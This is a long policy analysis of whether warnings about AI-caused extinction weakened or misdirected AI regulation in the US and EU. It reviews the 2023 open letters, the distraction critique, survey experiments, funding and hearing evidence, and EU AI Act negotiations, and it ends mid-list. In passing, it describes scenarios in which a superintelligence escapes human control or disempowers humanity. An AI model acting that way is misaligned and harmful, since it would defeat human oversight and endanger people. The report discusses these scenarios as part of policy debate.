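# Has existential-risk talk distorted the debate over regulating frontier AI?

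## What the claim says and what would make it true

Since 2023, leading AI researchers and company executives have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. Governments were only beginning to write rules for it, and the warnings became part of the debate over what those rules should cover and how strict they should be. Some critics think talk of extinction has made AI regulation later, weaker or worse aimed than it would otherwise have been. This is the distortion claim, and people still disagree about it. In September 2026, a panel at Brookings, a Washington think tank, discussed whether existential fears overshadow immediate threats (*Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, 2026).

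### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but newer models are now much stronger.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the concept to the early twenty-first century and cites a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But people also call a threat "existential" when they mean that a nation might not survive it. Testifying to the House select committee on competition with China in June 2025, Beall (2025) used the word both ways within about a minute, calling the race with China an "existential challenge" and saying that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, carried an "existential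 risk" for everyone. Scholars of AI's social harms also apply the word to risks that threaten particular individuals or communities, according to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The difference matters for policy because a government that fears for its nation's survival has a reason to build powerful AI before its rivals do, whereas fear of superintelligence itself is a reason to stop anyone from building it.

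A pause is a temporary halt or enforced slowdown in developing more capable AI models. The best-known call for one, a March 2023 open letter, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents object that a pause would delay AI's benefits and could let rivals gain a lead.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters in the United States because the states began regulating AI first. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported in November 2025 that there were no federal regulations on AI development and deployment. A state-law moratorium is a federal ban on states making or enforcing their own AI laws. Preemption can replace state laws with a federal standard, but a moratorium alone does not. The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but, as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually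 Assured Deregulation*, it never became law. In November 2025, Matsui (2025) and other members of Congress wrote to their leaders to oppose its return in the annual defence bill.

"Moratorium" therefore has two opposite meanings in this debate, a halt to state AI laws and a halt to AI development. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has supported the first and rejected the second, citing national security both times. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he defended the ban on state AI laws as vital for national security. *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ruled out a "moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China.

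### Who is arguing

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the debate into three camps and analyse one manifesto from each.

- **Existential-risk proponents.** Their text is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to disempower and wipe out humanity, and asks for a global "off switch" that could halt development.
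- **Accelerationists.** In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents technology as the cure for every material problem and regulators as an obstacle to it.
- **Critical AI scholars.** The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants research to serve marginalised communities, who should be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it.

The distraction argument comes mainly from the critical scholars, who say that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes today, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

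Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three manifestos present the future as settled unless the reader adopts the writer's remedy, which narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. They call MIRI's version "starkly binary" because it leaves a choice between a halt and annihilation. This does not show whether such framing has narrowed actual lawmaking. They do not trace how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews as a way to find out.

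One manifesto per camp is also a small sample. Bristow and colleagues point to open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and others who fit none of the usual labels. They also argue that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms support many of the same policies. Beall fits no camp, because his testimony warned about extinction but also called for "deregulation and acceleration" and suggested a treaty with China.

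### Three routes from a warning to weaker rules

Critics have described at least three ways in which warning that AI might kill everyone could lead to less regulation of AI, and each needs different evidence to support it.

The diversion version of the claim is that extinction warnings crowd out rules on present harms. A legislature has limited time and staff, and a committee that spends months on rogue superintelligence may never get to biased hiring software. Good evidence would be lawmakers shelving a bill on present harms to make room for one on catastrophe, or a regulator moving money and staff from present harms to catastrophic risks. Steady or growing work on present harms would count against the claim.

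The most careful test so far concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

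Survey participants do not set a committee's agenda, though. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments weigh against diversion in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers whether extinction talk causes political leaders to focus on future AI, and whether such a focus would take anything away from work on present harms. It finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. State legislation points the same way, since MeriTalk reported that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI laws in 2025, although that number doesn't show how many they would have passed in a calmer debate.

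Escalation requires governments to believe the warnings, or at least the part about AI's power. An official hears that AI may become powerful enough to end the world, concludes that it will also decide the contest between nations, and puts winning before safety. This leads to the race argument that a country must not regulate or slow its AI developers because a rival, usually China, would overtake it.

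Securitisation theory, from international relations, covers part of this. It holds that an issue becomes a security matter when political actors succeed in presenting it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. The theory doesn't specify the measures, which could include a crash programme to build AI first or, equally, licensing or a treaty. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, describes Chinese officials as treating such threats as challenges to social stability and responding with comprehensive state regulation. Abiri instead sees Beijing as loosening restraints to compete in the AI race, though he grants that its 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments while dropping blanket licensing.

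Warnings that AI threatens humanity can produce a race only if they turn into warnings that it threatens the nation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media, finds that these two framings are in tension.

The escalation claim would be stronger if officials cited superintelligence as their reason for dropping a rule, or if a race argument hardened after the warnings and borrowed their terms. It would be weaker if the same argument was already circulating about ordinary technology, or if officials who took the danger seriously sought restraint. Beall's testimony partly supports each side. He wanted deregulation so that America could win the commercial race, but said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the same House committee in 2026,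 drew a more cooperative conclusion. That September, he wrote to three Chinese AI companies that neither country wins if humans lose control of the technology, and asked about "kill switches" and international verification (IANS, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, 2026).

The all-or-nothing route requires both campaigners who demand a pause and opponents of regulation who make use of that demand. Suppose a bill would require AI companies to publish their safety plans. If prominent voices insist that only a worldwide halt will do, an opponent can present the bill as the first step to a shutdown and urge legislators to reject it for that reason. Evidence for this route would include an opponent responding to a modest proposal by attacking a pause. Stronger evidence would be a wavering lawmaker who changes sides because of that attack. Objections to the bill's own contents, such as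 its paperwork or its conflict with other states' laws, would count against this route, as would modest rules that pass while campaigners are calling for a halt. The demand for a halt might even help such rules pass by making a reporting duty look moderate.

Johnson came close to the pattern on September 13, 2026. Asked on television about regulation, he said China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). The same day, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quoted him on the need to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", so the subject had shifted from regulating AI to halting it. Yet Johnson had defended the ban on state AI laws fifteen months earlier, so his resistance to regulation cannot have begun with that month's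 talk of slowing down.

### Comparing the debate with one that never happened

The distortion claim is counterfactual. It compares the regulation that exists with the regulation that would exist if nobody had talked about extinction. Nobody can observe the second case, and a bill that failed after a wave of warnings may have failed for other reasons.

Critics cannot simply count the failures either, because the warnings may also have produced rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as a threshold for oversight. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates danger with computing scale and sidelines harm to workers and the economy. Someone who fears extinction could count the order as regulation that the warnings helped bring about, while a critical scholar could count it as regulation that they aimed badly. Whether the warnings made regulation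 later, weaker or worse aimed are therefore separate questions, and one episode can support one of these charges while undermining another.

A rival explanation is that industry interests and competition with China would have blocked regulation anyway. Its best support predates the warnings. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The same argument is now made against regulating AI, but Zuckerberg had prepared it to defend a social media company.

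In more recent accounts of the state-law moratorium, an opponent and a supporter name overlapping motives, and fear of extinction is again not among them. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* attributes the moratorium to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". Thierer, who supports a halt to state rules, told a House committee that excessive regulation from Europe and the states would squeeze American developers and hurt the effort to stay ahead of China.

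The two explanations are hard to separate completely because companies can profit from extinction talk. Bristow and colleagues list several ways. It makes a product sound powerful, which attracts staff and investors. It lets executives call for rules on hypothetical machines while avoiding rules on the products they sell now. It can also encourage red tape that large firms can afford and small competitors cannot, a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Industry may therefore have exerted some of its influence through the warnings. The rival explanation holds in a given case only if the companies could have won without them.

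Eight cases in Europe, California and Washington between 2023 and December 2026 allow some comparison. For each case, we can ask what people warned of (extinction, a smaller catastrophe, or defeat by another country), what rule someone proposed, what reason opponents gave against it, and what resulted.

The reason opponents gave is the most useful answer but also the least reliable, since a politician may offer a respectable reason for a vote that a donor wanted. If opponents gave the same reason before the warnings, or in debates where extinction never came up, the warnings explain little of their opposition. The strongest evidence for the distortion claim would be a reason that appeared only after a warning, relied on it, and persuaded someone to oppose a rule they might otherwise have supported.

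## The 2023 extinction warnings and the objection that they distract

Two public letters in the spring of 2023 led governments that were thinking about AI to consider the risk of human extinction. Within days of the first letter, critics argued that such warnings were a distraction.

### The two letters and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter on March 22, 2023. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduces the text. The signatories wanted the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

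The signatories also asked for lasting measures: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, an auditing system, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Someone worried about deepfakes or discrimination could support most of that list. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, which warns of propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation.

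The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms, and said discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers also needed attention. It answered the race argument by saying that six months is too short for another country to catch up. By September more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

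The second warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came on May 30 from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when it came out. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several Chinese researchers also signed.

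None of the three laboratory heads is among the main signatories that Stein-Perlman lists for the March letter. Signing the May statement committed them to much less, because it contained no policy. An executive could sign it and still support strict rules, weak rules or none. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and industry should confront the risk of extinction while also addressing misinformation and malicious use.

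### The case that the warnings distract

Some of the first objections came from researchers whose work the pause letter had cited. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team before founding DAIR, had written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the harms of large language models, with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* attributes the harms to people and companies that deploy automated systems, and calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In June 2023, at the digital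 rights conference RightsCon, Gebru questioned the motives of people who warn that AI could end the world while investing heavily in AI companies.

Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher and the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a similar argument. Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* reports that she responded to Hinton's resignation in May by saying the corporations controlling AI were the bigger danger. In a speech in Berlin the next month, she listed problems she thought the public was being led to overlook, including bias, disinformation and the use of AI to scan private messages on people's phones. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, noted that Marc Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, partly agreed with her. He too thought the extinction camp was unscientific,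 and he feared that its rules would create a government-protected cartel of AI companies. But Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, while Whittaker wanted tighter control of those companies and told Context, a news outlet, that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, summarises the editorial's two main complaints. One is that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts out other people. The other is that if people believe AI is about to become all-powerful, nations will race to build it, investors will fund the companies, and calls for regulation will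 weaken. The editors also thought the race would produce new AI weapons and make a catastrophic war more likely.

Kayser-Bril (2026) develops the charge against industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes current harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. His evidence is mostly about timing. The pause letter appeared while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed it paused. In September 2023 Ursula von der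 Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement's warning and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

This account fits Musk fairly well, since he had incorporated a new AI company on March 9, according to a news report quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. It fits the other signatories less well. The letter called for all the laboratories to stop together, so an executive who kept working after the others refused was not necessarily insincere. The Future of Life Institute also said it supported the AI Act, the law the letter supposedly drew attention away from, and later listed a stronger draft of the Act among the developments that followed the letter. Neither the institute nor Kayser-Bril shows that the letter caused what came after it. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that the executives coordinated, and thinks they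 more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

### Testing the argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in formal steps so they could test each one. They assembled the argument from popular articles and do not attribute all of it to any single critic.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
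   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that extinction talk distracts. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

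Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did rise, nearly octupling from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But the simplest explanation is the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. More money could also pay for work on present harms. The paper says less about *Nature*'s point about a race between nations. It correctly notes that some warnings concern AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which does not require an all-powerful machine. But the pause letter's signatories wrote about minds that might replace humanity, and a government could plausibly read that as a reason to build them first. Investment figures cannot show whether any government did, so the reasons officials gave for their decisions are better evidence.

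Swoboda and colleagues respond to the complaint that executives dominate the debate by pointing out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the May statement. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, but by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that AI executives have influence because they have money and power. That is probably true, but the warnings could still have given executives extra authority in 2023 by making them seem like the people who best understood the danger.

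There is little evidence on how companies frame the discussion. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, the company responded to a present harm, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Later that year, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to distract people with future dangers would have little reason to suppress such warnings. But these are only two episodes, and the heads of three laboratories did sign a statement about extinction.

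On legislation, the paper cites California Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. These examples contradict the claim that politicians turned to future AI and neglected present harms.

The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so one risk can gain attention only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues think attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning training data, for example, might reduce bias but do nothing about a system that escapes human control. They therefore reject the argument but leave room for a small distracting effect.

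One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check the public examples, but the authors chose which ones to use and how to state the argument.

Their version also leaves out the best explanation any critic has offered of how the warnings could distract. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that legislatures, academics and funders can take on only so many problems at once, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take time and money from privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers.

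Richards and colleagues add that rules written to prevent extinction might interfere with other goals. A ban on publishing powerful models openly could reduce the chance of a rogue system spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They want some research on extreme risks to continue, and they grant that the warnings have drawn policymakers' attention to AI safety. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so this side of the debate also has ties to interested parties.

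How much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is. Richards and colleagues compare it to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so improbable that societies spend little on preventing it. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues instead that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. Many AI researchers put the danger far higher. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

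Price's principle is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't be used to work out how many hearings or grants the risk should get. He thinks governments should work on short-term and long-term risks together, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Richards and colleagues doubt that institutions have the capacity to do both. This disagreement is factual, and evidence about individuals and institutions can help resolve it.

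### The Zurich experiments

The survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, provide evidence about individual readers. They involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants outside the control group each read five headlines on a single theme, with short introductions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Some ratings used a scale from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 10.

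The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards because, with many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect (β) | Adjusted P |
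|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
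| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted readers. In February, the headlines significantly increased the belief that AI could cause present harms.

The exception is the drop in the impact rating in May. It missed the threshold by a thousandth and would have passed easily before adjustment, so a critic can reasonably take it as a hint of distraction. But the drop did not recur in June, when each participant rated every statement instead of one per category, and chance is a likely explanation.

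Participants in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and thought present harms more likely.

The experiments measure the response to five headlines, read once. Years of repeated coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also let people give high scores to everything, but institutions have limited time, money and staff. A foundation that cares about both problems has to divide one budget between them, and an engineer who takes a job testing models for dangerous capabilities is no longer available to audit a welfare agency's algorithm. Institutions could therefore move work from current harms to extinction risk even if nobody's opinion changed. Alarm about extinction could also increase work on current harms, if it brought new money and staff to AI policy in general.

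### Laws, searches, grants and hearings

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence about institutions from a compilation from late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction-risk camp than to its critics, but looked in policy, search traffic and funding for signs of harm to the critics' causes.

Members of the US Congress kept working on present harms after the two letters. Between June and November 2023 they introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI content, privacy technology, workers' rights, disclosure of AI-generated material, election interference and deepfakes. Bills are easy to introduce and most never become law, so these show that members were interested but not that Congress was ready to act. The best example of attention shifting towards extinction risk is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three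 of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

Internet searches for prominent critics and their organisations mostly held steady or grew after the letters. A statistical model in the compilation estimates how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other AI topics. Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. As interest in extinction risk rose, searches for copyright fell and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, increased. The model assumes that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which its author admits is unrealistic.

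The funding figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The same month it gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Extinction talk clearly did not leave these groups without funding. But the figures end only months after the letters, and without knowing how much went to research on extinction risk, we can't tell whether the critics' share rose or fell.

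Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument. After the Zurich study came out in 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think policy coalitions had been distracted either. He thought the people working on safety and those working on ethics had often benefited from each other, starting with Biden's order.

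In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She agrees with the critics that the hearings sidelined present harms such as scams and environmental damage, but she traces this to three other ideas. Witnesses and senators spoke of AI's enormous benefits, treated its development as inevitable, and described American AI as an expression of American values that competed with China's. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, told senators to weigh the dangers against "preserving the U.S. lead".

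Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. His objection was that a pause was unrealistic, and he did not say that the country needed to win a race to superintelligence.

Leach's study is useful because it identifies a rival cause of neglect, but it doesn't measure extinction talk separately. She looked for industry's influence on how people understood AI, which made her more likely to find it, and she didn't count the minutes spent on each kind of harm. The hear ­ings' titles suggest a more mixed agenda, since one hearing was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, both current concerns.

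International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. If extinction warnings had been holding back rules on present harms, this shift should have made such rules easier to pass. Results in the United States were mixed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate deepfakes made with AI, became federal law in May 2025, but days later the House voted for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A new administration had also taken office in January, so neither event is strong evidence of what effect the decline in extinction talk had.

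### Which warnings move people

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that talking about it is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, come from organisations that campaign or advise on AI risk and want the public to demand regulation. They report that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the May statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

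In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. There were three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which the Zurich rating scales did not.

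Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The test did not examine any of these explanations.

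Each theme had three messages, so the wording of any one can matter a great deal. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The ranking is also relative, so a message in last place might still persuade some people. Calling a message compelling is easier than writing to a representative. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

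These results suggest that extinction warnings were too weak to crowd present harms out of the public's mind. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists decide it. If they are right, campaigners who spent 2023 talking about extinction might have built public pressure for rules by talking about jobs and children instead. To show that their choice weakened regulation, someone would have to find a bill that failed for lack of public pressure and that a different campaign could have saved.

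## The EU AI Act: duties for powerful models, then delay

The European Union was already writing an AI law when the extinction warnings appeared, so its drafts show what lawmakers wanted before and after the warnings. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft would regulate uses of AI according to their risk, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) notes that the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk. A company that supplied only the underlying model would have to do little more than cooperate with the firms building products on it.

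### How general-purpose models entered the Act

General-purpose models, or foundation models, such as GPT-4, can perform many tasks. A law that regulates AI by its use fits them badly, because their developers may not know what other companies will build with them. Member state governments took up this problem in 2022, before either of the 2023 letters. France proposed extending some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, and the governments agreed on a version of this on December 6, 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That version had a large gap, because developers could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

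The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it could take account of ChatGPT and the warnings. In April 2023, less than a month after the pause letter, Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023) and other members working on the Act urged companies to show restraint in pursuing "very powerful" AI and to keep control of it. They also promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models", which Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) quoted that summer.

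Parliament adopted its position on June 14. It would require developers of every foundation model to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose when content was AI-made and summarise the copyrighted works used in training. Most of these duties addressed concerns about present harms.

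Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, quoted the extinction statement to Parliament that September. She then asked members to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible" and proposed a global scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change. Later in the speech, she brought up the American voluntary rules that Kayser-Bril criticises her for praising. She wanted companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily, as a stopgap until the binding Act came into force.

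### The objection from Paris, Berlin and Rome

Two months later France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the binding duties on models. They wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe reported that developers would publish technical information about each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to TechInformed, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", whereas people who fear that a model could escape human control see the risk in the technology.

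The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their resistance to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, were young developers of foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, published a joint letter objecting that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". It added that only 3 percent of the world's AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, came from the EU. The signatories asked lawmakers not to regulate European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale", as ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* reported. European executives had also asked for a revised Act in the *Open Letter EU AI Act* to protect competitiveness. This resembles the race argument, but the signatories feared losing an industry, and their case did not depend on superintelligence.

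People worried about extinction and people worried about human rights both opposed the three governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* accused the three of endangering the whole law. The institute had published the pause letter, so its lobbying for a stricter Act counts against Kayser-Bril's account of that letter.

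The Commission offered a weaker compromise that still put heavier duties on more powerful models. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, and Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct.

### The computing threshold and the duties above it

Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Openly released models, whose internal parameters are available to anyone, are exempt from some of these duties. Models with "systemic risk" face further duties, and open release does not exempt them.

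The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a text from the last days of the talks, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, threaten public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread widely.

Officials cannot observe such a risk directly before a model is in use, so the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). To estimate the total, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the seconds of training. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform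 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The European Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed models in this class. Biden's executive order used a threshold ten times higher.

A developer that crosses the line must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, for instance because of its test results or its number of users. Above the line, developers must:

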